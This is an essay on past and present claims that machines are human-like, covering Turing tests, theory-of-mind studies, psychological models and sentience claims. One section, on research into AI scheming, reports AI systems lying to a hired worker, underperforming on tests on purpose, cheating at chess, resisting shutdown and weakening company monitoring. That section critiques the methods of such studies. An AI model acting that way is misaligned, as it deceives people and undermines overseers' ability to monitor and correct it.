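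*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports experiments that began in 2025. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then judged which was the person. This is harder for the machine than a one-on-one conversation because the interrogator can compare the two. A machine that nobody can tell from a person should be chosen as the person half the time.

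The researchers gave some of the models a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with facts about the game and recent news. Other models also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| System | Persona | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
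|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |

The persona doubled the win rate of GPT-4.5, which otherwise did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a program almost sixty years older. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person as the human nearly three-quarters of the time, and the result held among both psychology students in San Diego and paid online volunteers. LLaMa won 65% of its games with the volunteers but 45% with the students, who may have had more shared slang and local knowledge to ask about.

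The study included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were not simply guessing. They usually spotted it, and some who judged it human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. The fifteen-minute games addressed the complaint that five minutes is too short. Participants sent almost three times as many messages, and both models still passed.

This claim about human-like behaviour held up, because a language model with suitable instructions can pass for a person in a typed conversation of up to 15 minutes. The premise that claims of human-like AI have always failed is therefore false if it covers claims about behaviour.

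Ben Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so. A later experiment suggests they can work this out too. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 a description of their game and had it write its own role instructions. They expected it to fail because the game was in Finnish, a language with much less training text and a wide gap between its formal and everyday forms. In 36 games, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

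Their criterion for a pass was that judges did not do significantly better than chance, which a small study can meet too easily. Thirty-six games were too few to reliably detect a modest advantage for the judges, and the study included no weak program like ELIZA to test whether they could spot a machine at all. The judges' methods are more informative. Those who relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right. Judges did best when they probed for known weaknesses of language models.

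### What passing leaves open

Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can seem more human than a human because success in the game depends on what interrogators expect people and machines to be like. GPT-4.5 fitted the interrogators' idea of a person better than the real people did, and the real people might have done better if they too had been told to act like an introvert who uses slang. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, which Turing had expected to matter most. Small talk was far more common, and not knowing something was one of the best signs that a witness was human.

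A machine that passes may still write differently from a person. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, collected answers to questions about short stories from people and from GPT-5. They trained a simple statistical model to tell the answers apart using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors, and it was right 92.5% of the time. Human judges who saw the same pairs of answers did only modestly better than chance, while GPT-5 was very good at the task. The study used single written answers rather than conversations, so the figure may not apply to a model playing a persona.

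Results are more mixed in other settings. For *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats of four. Participants sometimes mistook models for people, but the humans' messages still had recognizable, though not unmistakable, human traits. In the spoken test reported in *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged speech systems to be human 0% to 38% of the time, depending on the system, and real speakers 70% to 87% of the time. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

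### Theory of mind

*Theory of mind* is the ability to keep track of what other people know, want and believe. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In a classic example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally did not see this will say that Sally will look for it in the basket.

In 2023 Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that language models could solve such stories and suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of their improving language skills. The age he matched them with changed as the models and tests did. He first put GPT-3.5 at the level of nine-year-olds. *Making sense of transformer success* gives his result as three years for GPT-3.5 and seven for GPT-4. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many tasks as six-year-olds,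 on 40 stories written for the study by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis.

The ages are lower partly because Kosinski made the test stricter. In the version published in 2024, a model got credit for a story only if it also solved variants in which the character's belief was true and variants in which the two locations or contents were swapped. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks under this rule. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* cites a figure of 90% from another version.

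Kosinski argued from his results that either language models have theory of mind, or the tests that psychologists have used for decades do not measure it. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, rejected both options after making small changes to the stories. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam would think it held chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability to Sam believing that it was full of chocolate. It gave 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

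Ullman also altered the other kind of story. John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. When Ullman asked where Mark thought the cat was, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the basket, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

Average scores hide failures like these, and Ullman thinks the failures should count for more than the averages. If a machine gets 100 problems like 5 × 5 right but cannot do 213 × 261, we suspect that it memorized the easy answers, not that it has mostly learned to multiply. He also thinks that a test can be good evidence about children and poor evidence about machines, because we already have reasons to think that other people reach answers in roughly the way we do. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend ruling out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one at a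 time, as researchers do when they study animals.

Ullman's own paper shows how fragile GPT-3.5's answers were. An earlier version reported one more failure than it should have, because an extra space in the story changed the model's preferred answer.

Later models did much better. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, GPT-4 matched or beat a sample of 1,907 people on tests of understanding false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It struggled to recognize faux pas, but follow-up tests suggested that it made the right inference but was too cautious to commit to it.

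de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new puzzles using Ullman's alterations, in case the originals had found their way into training data. Models that reason step by step before answering, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek's R1, passed most of them. Nearly all failed two kinds. In one, the containers were transparent, and in the other, the object was *on* a container instead of *in* it, so that anyone walking into the room would see it. Claude's reasoning called one of these "a classic false belief task" and went on to give the classic answer.

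This is a narrower version of Ullman's complaint. The researchers think these two puzzles are hard because solving them easily requires picturing the scene. But they did not test the puzzles on people, and Ying and colleagues found that people often disagree with the official answers to such tests.

Predicting what a character in a story will do is also different from using the prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models that can state what someone believes do not always act accordingly. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested this with games played for points. In one game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adjusted to what it thought the employee expected, so the player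 could do well only by anticipating what the program would do.

GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players. Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 earned less, though GPT-4.1 caught up when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before making its own. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 adapted to each opponent and did better than people.

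Kosinski's claim was premature in 2023 as a description of behaviour, but it is much closer to the truth now. How the models produce that behaviour is less clear. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Zhu and colleagues (2024) found two fairly small models that kept a character's belief and the true state of the world separate in their internal activity. That is some evidence of a human-like way of thinking, since the Sally story requires keeping the two apart. But a model that does this and still misses a flower in plain view is not tracking beliefs quite as people do.

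### Centaur

In July 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced a model called Centaur in a *Nature* paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They described it as able to predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in natural language. They built it by further training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. The experiments covered subjects including gambling, memory and learning.

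They then tested Centaur on participants whose data had been left out of its training. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with about 57% for the models that psychologists had built for particular tasks, and it did better than those models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure, or left a whole type of experiment out of the training. After training, its internal activity matched recordings of human brain activity more closely than before.

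Critics accepted that Centaur predicts well but denied that this makes it a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues gave it tasks where human limits are well known. Centaur could recall 256 digits, while most people manage about seven, and could produce reaction times of a millisecond. In these respects it fails to be human-like in the ordinary sense, because any account of human memory has to explain why people forget.

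Wei Liu and Nai Ding, of Zhejiang University, tested whether Centaur was using the descriptions of the experiments. When they replaced a description with an instruction to pick a particular option, Centaur tended to keep predicting what people had chosen in the original task. A human participant would have followed the new instruction. The result suggests that some of Centaur's success comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a person's habit of repeating the last one, which it could use without understanding the task.

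The *Nature* paper contains a partial reply to both criticisms. Its tests with new cover stories and new types of experiment are hard to pass by memory alone. Binz and colleagues present Centaur as an aid to building theories as well as a first candidate for a unified model. In their example, people chose between two products using experts' ratings. The researchers wrote a simple rule that might explain the choices, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted but the rule did not, and used them to find what the rule was missing. The revised rule predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and people could read it, which they could not do with Centaur.

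This is a good use for a model that predicts without explaining, and it does not require Centaur to think like a person. The claim that Centaur predicts choices in experiments like those it was trained on has held up, but the suggestion in the word "cognition" that it captures how people reach those choices has not.

### Stand-ins for people

Researchers could save time and money by questioning a language model instead of people, if the model can predict what people will answer. In 2023 the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real American survey respondents, including their age, race and politics, and had it predict how each had voted. Its predictions closely matched the votes the respondents reported. The same year, Danica Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 situations and people's average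 ratings.

Much of this high figure may come from easy cases. Nearly everyone rates murder below rudeness, and rudeness below helping a stranger, so any model that gets the broad order right will score well. Someone running a study needs to know whether the model also follows people on the fine distinctions that the study is about.

Sarah Schröder and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). They took situations from the earlier moral research and changed a word or two in each to alter its meaning substantially. To invent an example, a person who sets traps for the rats next door could become one who sets traps for the cats next door. People's ratings shifted with the meaning, but the models' ratings, even Centaur's, tended to stay close to the originals. The models also differed a good deal from one another on the new items, so a researcher's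 findings might depend on which model they used. Schröder and colleagues conclude that researchers should check a model against human answers in every new application, which removes most of the savings.

Other evidence is more favorable to the models. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments run on representative samples of Americans. Its predictions of how much each treatment would change people's answers correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects. The correlation was no lower for studies that had not been published when the model was trained, so memorized results cannot explain its success at forecasting these average effects.

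Models are weaker at predicting individuals and the spread of opinion. James Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT's simulated survey answers varied less than real ones, and that the same instructions gave different results a few months later. Binz, Akata and colleagues also found that personal details hardly improve a model's predictions. Giving a model much more information about each person can help. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, then gave a model the transcripts. The model matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

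Language models are useful for estimating how a large group will respond to a familiar kind of question, and a model given a two-hour interview with a particular person can imitate that person's opinions fairly well. They are not a general replacement for human participants, and their failures tend to occur in studies that ask something new.

### LaMDA and claims of experience

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, made the best-known claim about human-like experience in June 2022, when he told the *Washington Post* that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient. He published an edited transcript in which LaMDA's replies described a deep fear of being turned off, which they compared to death. Lemoine said he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist. Google replied that its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence did not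 support them. It put him on leave and dismissed him in July.

Lemoine's evidence was weak because LaMDA seemed to give the answers its questioners expected. In the transcript, he asks whether it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and it agrees. When Nitasha Tiku, the *Post*'s reporter, asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no and called itself an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine said LaMDA was telling her what she wanted to hear. He was probably right, but that explains his own conversations just as well. The writer and researcher Janelle Shane made the same point by asking GPT-3 what it was like to be a squirrel, and GPT-3 described the experience enthusiastically.

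This showed only that LaMDA's words were not evidence either way about whether it had feelings. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem. A system that has learned from human descriptions of feeling can produce the signs we use to recognize feeling in one another, whether or not it has any.

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that the company did not know whether its models were conscious and was open to the idea that they could be. Douthat had brought up Anthropic's tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 put the probability that it was conscious at 15% to 20%. Amodei's claim is much more cautious than Lemoine's, and the model's estimate adds little support for it because of the gaming problem.

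Some replies, like Suleyman's warning about machines that only seem conscious, are about the effects of such talk. Others deny that machines can be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *The Mythology of Conscious AI*, published in January 2026, that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He also argued that we tend to see it in language models because in people it accompanies intelligence and speech. He did not claim to have proved this. The philosopher Tom McClelland thinks we may never be able to tell whether a machine is conscious, and so recommends agnosticism.

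The claim about experience is therefore harder to test than the other four. Interrogators can catch a program that fails to pass for human, and psychologists can compare its answers with a child's, but nobody has a test for experience that both sides would accept. Lemoine's critics could show that his reasons were bad, but not that his conclusion was false.

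## Why the claims failed

Lemoine's critics could not show that LaMDA felt nothing, but many earlier claims plainly failed, and people disagree about why. Some blame researchers and users for inferring too much from what a program did. Others blame the tests, or the money and publicity that rewarded bold announcements. Defenders of AI reply that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it, so some of the recorded failures reflect only a change of definition. If old claims failed because of bad tests, a better test may settle the next one, but if critics moved the standard, the old "failures" are no evidence against the machines.

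### Names that assume the answer

The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) that his colleagues named parts of their programs after the mental powers they hoped to build. He called such names *wishful mnemonics*. If a program's main loop is called "UNDERSTAND", both the programmer and people who read the code will tend to assume that it understands something. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his remedy, which was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented part of understanding.

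The General Problem Solver, which was less general than its name implied, is the clearest example in the record. But names cannot be the whole explanation. Weizenbaum named ELIZA after the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess. The name was an open reference to keeping up appearances, but users still attributed understanding to the program.

A researcher can also use a mental word correctly and still mislead people. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes Philip Agre, who wrote in 1997 that the practical purpose of AI research is to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary", such as planning and choosing. Researchers define "planning" formally, build a program that fits the definition and report that it plans. The report is true in their sense of the word but much less impressive than it sounds. Agre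 did not think they were trying to deceive anyone.

This way of writing has become more common. In *AnthroScore*, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) used a language model to judge whether a sentence about a technology reads as if its subject were a person. They found that such wording rose steadily over 15 years of research papers, and that it was more common in news headlines than in the papers the news stories cited. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) adapted the method and found at least one such sentence in over 40% of abstracts about large language models in January 2023, and in 48% by December 2024. Mitchell thinks this shorthand misleads the public and can affect how experts think about their own systems, though she accepts that IBM's scientists knew their Watson system did not read as people do.

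### The ELIZA effect

Wishful names mislead people who read about a program, and the ELIZA effect misleads its users. In ordinary conversation, listeners constantly and unconsciously work out what a speaker meant. They do the same with a program, so they supply much of the understanding they find in its replies.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, which is often a sensible way to predict what something will do. Someone playing against a chess computer, for example, does well to assume that it "wants" to protect its queen. But it is a mistake to treat a successful prediction as a discovery about what is inside the machine.

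The ELIZA effect explains the reactions of ELIZA's users and of Lemoine, and some of Eugene Goostman's success, since judges who believed they were talking to a boy made allowances for him. Knowing how a program works is little protection, as Weizenbaum's secretary showed. Suspicion helps more, and interrogators in the recent Turing tests, who were trying to catch a machine, usually spotted ELIZA. The ELIZA effect does not explain why claims about SHRDLU and MYCIN failed. Those programs did draw correct conclusions, but people wrongly expected the same methods to work elsewhere.

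### The monkey and the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, called that mistake the *first-step fallacy*. In his 2012 paper *A History of First Step Fallacies*, he credits the term to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to take a limited early success as evidence that more of the same work will reach the goal. Calling something a first step assumes that a last step exists. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Each branch does bring the monkey closer to the moon, so measurements of its progress would look encouraging until it reached the top of the tree.

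Bar-Hillel had watched this happen in machine translation. By 1952, researchers were simulating programs that replaced each Russian word with one or more English ones. An expert reader could usually understand the result with enough effort, and further improvements came quickly. But Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, pointed out that this kind of improvement would never resolve some ambiguities. In "slow neutrons and protons", grammar does not determine whether the protons are slow too, so a translator has to know some physics. He concluded that complete automation was "wholly utopian".

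He was right that a better dictionary would not solve the problem, but wrong that translation could not be completely automated. Programs that learn from enormous amounts of text now translate scientific papers well.

Some first steps do lead further. In 2021 Mitchell's examples of the fallacy included a description of OpenAI's GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". Developers have since enlarged and further trained models of the same kind, and their successors write working software and prove new theorems. The description has held up much better than the claims made for SHRDLU. There was also some evidence for it at the time, because researchers had found that models' prediction errors fell smoothly with more data and computing power. That evidence did not establish which abilities would follow, but it did bear on whether larger models would keep improving. SHRDLU's admirers had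 no comparable measurements of how it performed in larger and larger worlds.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, identifies four false assumptions that make researchers overconfident. These researchers assume that narrow abilities lie on a continuum with general intelligence (the first-step fallacy), that using human words to describe what programs do is harmless, that tasks easy for people are easy for machines, and that intelligence is all in the brain.

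The assumption about easy tasks explains a good deal about Simon's forecasts. He once said that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than the tenth of a second in which you recognize your mother. If that were true, researchers who had built a machine that could prove theorems and play chess would have finished the hard part. But the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make machines reason like adults than to make them perceive and move like a one-year-old. He thought we underrate these skills because evolution has made us so good at them. His view fits the order of events, since a computer won at chess decades before any could hold a conversation, and housework is still hard for robots.

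The record gives less support to Mitchell's claim that intelligence is not all in the brain. She cites research suggesting that human thought depends on the body and the emotions, and argues that nobody has shown that pure rationality can exist without them. She uses this against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because if she is right, a generally intelligent machine might need human-like motives too. But language models have no bodies and still acquired much of the everyday knowledge and conversational skill that earlier programs lacked. This is evidence that such abilities don't require a body, though it leaves open whether a machine without one could think as people do.

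### Tests that machines pass by other means

A test for people depends on assumptions about how people reach their answers. A child who does well in a reading test has almost certainly read the passage, but a program may have found clues in the questions that give away the answers. Mitchell notes that researchers name their tests after the abilities they hope to measure, such as "reading comprehension". When a program beats the average human score, the press reports that computers read better than people.

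One such test gave programs a claim and a reason for it, and asked which of two further statements connected them. BERT, a Google language model, scored 77%, three points below untrained people. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao explained the score by showing that certain words, such as "not", appeared more often in the right answers (cited in Thais, 2024, *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*). Scores fell to chance when they added a copy of each question with the claim reversed, so that the other statement became correct and the words no longer helped.

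Ullman's altered theory-of-mind stories worked on the same principle, as do image-recognition tests that show familiar objects in unusual positions. One program, described in The Conversation, mistook a school bus lying on its side for a snowplow 97% of the time. But a failure on an altered test should be interpreted as carefully as a success on the original. Ying and colleagues cite research showing that a task's incidental demands can hide a model's ability, much as a written arithmetic test would hide the ability of a child who can add but not read. Testing people on the altered version helps show whether it has become harder in some irrelevant way.

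Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that AIs look human-like in loose tests, that stricter tests then debunk the likeness, and that this cycle will continue for as long as researchers believe machine learning can produce human-like minds in the short run. Kosinski's claim fits the first half of this account, but it fits the second half less well because later models passed most of the stricter tests. Models also passed harder versions of the Turing test.

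### What the apes taught

Psychologists had similar trouble with animals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s with recent research on AI *scheming*, in which an AI secretly and strategically pursues goals that people do not want.

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their own child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird", and people took this as a newly invented name. She may simply have named the water and then the bird. Even an apt combination would mean little without a count of all her other combinations. To take invented numbers, if a chimpanzee made 10,000 pairs of signs at random and one in 500 happened to suit the occasion, her trainers could report 20 apt combinations that involved no understanding.

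Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would learn language. But when he studied recordings of Nim's lessons, he found that the trainers were prompting the signs without realizing it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long but used only five different signs, "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you", repeated in no grammatical order. Terrace proposed that Nim had learned to keep signing until the food arrived. Funding for ape language research collapsed after he published.

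The trainers had repeated the mistake made with Clever Hans, a horse that amazed crowds in the early twentieth century by tapping out the answers to sums. His trainer was unconsciously signaling him to stop at the right number. The remedy is to have someone who doesn't know the answer ask the question.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the research on scheming, and their examples show which controls would help:

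- *Count how often it happens.* A famous story has GPT-4 hiring a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lying to him about being blind. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.
- *Compare it with a case where the suspected cause is absent.* In one study, models deliberately underperformed on a test of dangerous knowledge. Their instructions had told them to, so the result may show only that models follow instructions.
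- *Decide in advance what would count.* A study of cheating at chess found that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. This is good evidence, but the researchers' definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones.
- *Tell the same story without the menace.* Researchers told models to solve as many problems as possible and also to shut down, and some models kept working. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model an equally contradictory instruction about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the first result tells us little about a wish to survive.

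The dessert test would be a good way to find out why a model avoids shutdown, but an agent that wavers over being switched off is dangerous whatever the reason. Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely. Their criticism of contrived stories does not apply to the misbehaviour that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, which happened in real use. Their warning about words such as "pretend" and "know" still applies, since OpenAI could not explain why its agents had weakened the company's monitoring.

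AI researchers can correct these errors much faster than Terrace could, because they can run a model thousands of times with one word changed and examine its internal activity. The ape research also shows that a badly supported claim may turn out to be true. Francine Patterson, who taught signs to the gorilla Koko, declared in 1978 that language was no longer the exclusive domain of man. Summerfield and colleagues think she was right in the end, though the first non-human to master language was an AI.

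### Money, press and prestige

Like Terrace's field, which had a strong reason to believe in its apes, AI has had plenty of reasons to believe in its machines. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM staged a public demonstration of machine translation. According to Asia Times, a computer translated 60 Russian sentences into English, one every six or seven seconds, and the press covered it widely. The program had a vocabulary of about 250 words. Bar-Hillel wrote that the demonstration proved nothing to experts but made translation a matter of international prestige, and the Soviet Union soon joined in. Bar-Hillel (1959) recalled that in 1952 the world had spent little more than $10,000 on machine translation. By 1964 American government agencies had spent about $16 million.

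Bar-Hillel expected further demonstrations, and did a rough calculation to help newspaper readers resist them. A human translator might take two hours to translate a page, while a machine would take a minute at about the same price. But if 100 scientists read the page, and the machine's clumsy English makes each of them take 12 minutes instead of six, they lose ten hours to save the translator two. The demonstration would impress people because it showed how fast the machine translated but not how much time its readers lost.

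Commercial incentives now work in much the same way. Thais reports that private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, and that investors who expect quick returns encourage developers to exaggerate how new and capable their work is. In 2015, the Chinese company Baidu went further and used extra accounts to test its system on the ImageNet picture benchmark far more often than the rules allowed, which let it choose the version that happened to score best.

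Researchers knew that exaggeration could hurt them. At a 1984 conference, a panel that included a journalist and an official from the Pentagon's research agency discussed what would happen if expectations collapsed (AI Magazine, 1985). McDermott imagined every start-up failing and everybody hurriedly renaming their research projects. Mitchell, who finished her doctorate in 1990, was advised to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

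Incentives explain why some claims were so bold, and why the Navy's claims about the perceptron were bolder than Rosenblatt's. They don't explain well why the claims were wrong. In 1998, Simon still defended forecasts he had made forty years earlier, though he had little to gain from doing so. Researchers who worry about dangerous AI have incentives too, and Summerfield and colleagues suspect that they are also inclined to find what they are looking for.

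### Moved goalposts

Defenders of AI complain that a task stops counting as intelligent once a machine can do it. In 1983, Rich defined AI as getting computers to do what people currently do better. Under that definition, a task is no longer AI once computers do it better than people, so no finished success can count as AI.

The makers of AI systems also move the goalposts, usually to make success easier to claim. Mitchell mentions attempts to claim "full self-driving" by redefining the term after forecasts of driverless cars by 2020 had failed. Tesla sold a product under that name while telling California's regulators that it could not drive autonomously. The original standard was still the right one, and other cars later met it, including Waymo's, which carry paying passengers without a driver in several American cities.

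Chess shows how to tell a moved goalpost from a test that turned out to be bad. One of at least three claims people attached to the game was Simon's forecast that a computer would be world champion. The forecast came true late, but Deep Blue's successors have put it beyond dispute. Someone who still calls it a failure because the machines do not think like Kasparov has moved the goalposts, since the forecast was only about the result.

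Dreyfus made a claim on the other side, that machines could play checkers but not chess. Seymour Papert's 1968 reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, attacks the explanation he gave. An MIT program had beaten Dreyfus himself at chess the year before. His claim about what computers could do was wrong, and defending it now by saying that computers do not "really" play would be changing the claim after it failed.

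The third claim was that anything able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Douglas Hofstadter guessed as much in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), imagining a program that might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. When Deep Blue began winning games against Kasparov in 1996, he said that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He had good grounds for changing his mind, though it can look like moving the goalposts. Deep Blue's method was known, and examining millions of positions a second does not require understanding anything else. It was also easy to check that the machine could do nothing but play chess, so its wins were not evidence of general intelligence.

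A critic who abandons a test after a machine passes should therefore explain how the machine passed without the ability being tested, and show separately that it lacks that ability. Ullman did both by changing the test so that the popcorn was in a transparent bag. A critic who rejected the theory-of-mind tests today only because models do well on them would be doing neither.

What the critic said beforehand also matters. Ying and colleagues cite the philosopher Ned Block, who argued in 1981 that a system could give human-like answers without really thinking. Anyone who agreed with Block then can dismiss the Turing test results now without changing their standard, but people who accepted Turing's test until language models passed it have more to explain.

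## What a record of failed claims can prove

Ullman had to examine GPT-3.5 closely to show that it could pass a test without following the story. A sceptic who relies on the record doesn't need to examine a new machine to doubt it. People have announced human-like machines for seventy years and have mostly been wrong, so the next announcement will probably be wrong too. The record gives much weaker support to the further conclusion, which some sceptics draw, that nobody could ever build such a machine.

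### Turing on induction

In 1950 Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, such as telling right from wrong, falling in love, or enjoying strawberries and cream. People seldom gave reasons for these claims, and he thought they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one. Turing called this "scientific induction" and thought it failed here because the sample was too small. He compared it to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

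He blamed many of the familiar limitations on a lack of storage. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare, so people had based their ideas of machines on ones with almost no memory.

Turing made a similar point about Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to originate anything." He agreed that she had no evidence it could. But the engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that did originate things. Although Lovelace knew the design well, she could not infer its limits from what she had seen.

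This reply works well against generalizations about machines, because machines change, but less well against distrust of the people making the claims, whose hopes and incentives may be much the same as in 1958.

### How bad the record is

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts to help the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, decide how far to discount new ones. He read or skimmed several histories of AI and traced well-known predictions to their original sources to read them in context. He also tried to judge what he would have believed at the time.

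He found that over-promising about human-level machines was concentrated between 1956 and 1973. In 1962, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, which companies could sell without anyone thinking of them as human-like. The story of repeated over-promising therefore combines a wave of claims about general intelligence with a later wave of claims about useful products.

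Some of the most quoted forecasts are also less reliable evidence than they seem. Minsky's prediction of a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, and Minsky denied having said it. The same article calls Turing "Ronald" and claims that a robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any work a man can do comes just before a passage in which he expects people to keep an advantage in rough physical work and some kinds of problem-solving, and Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence. The context helps Simon only a little, because he was saying which jobs people would do more cheaply, and he still thought machines would be technically capable of all of them. Minsky's 1967 book also predicted that the problem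 of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Collecting only the bold predictions makes the early field look more confident than it was, because most researchers published no date and those who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later still.

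### Two calculations

Suppose, for illustration, that people have made ten claims to have built a human-like machine, and all ten have failed. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next claim will succeed, for someone who knows nothing except the tally. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the chance is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no attempts, the rule gives 1/2. After ten failures it gives 1/12, or about 8%, so the record greatly lowers the estimate for the eleventh claim.

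To find out what the same failures say about possibility, compare two hypotheses that seem equally likely at the start. On the first, human-like AI is impossible, so every claim is bound to fail. On the second, it is possible, but each early claim had a 95% chance of failing because computers were small and methods poor. The second hypothesis gives ten failures in a row a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the probability that human-like AI is impossible becomes

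0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.63.

Ten failures out of ten have raised the probability only from 50% to about 63%, because failure was likely under both hypotheses. At this rate, it would take 58 failures in a row to reach 95%.

The result depends on how good a chance the early claimants had. If each had an even chance of success in a world where human-like AI was possible, ten straight failures would have a one-in-a-thousand chance in that world, and the probability that human-like AI is impossible would rise to 99.9%. So a sceptic who wants to prove impossibility from the record has to argue that programs like ELIZA and SHRDLU would probably have been human-like if any program could be, which is very hard to believe because they had so little knowledge of the world.

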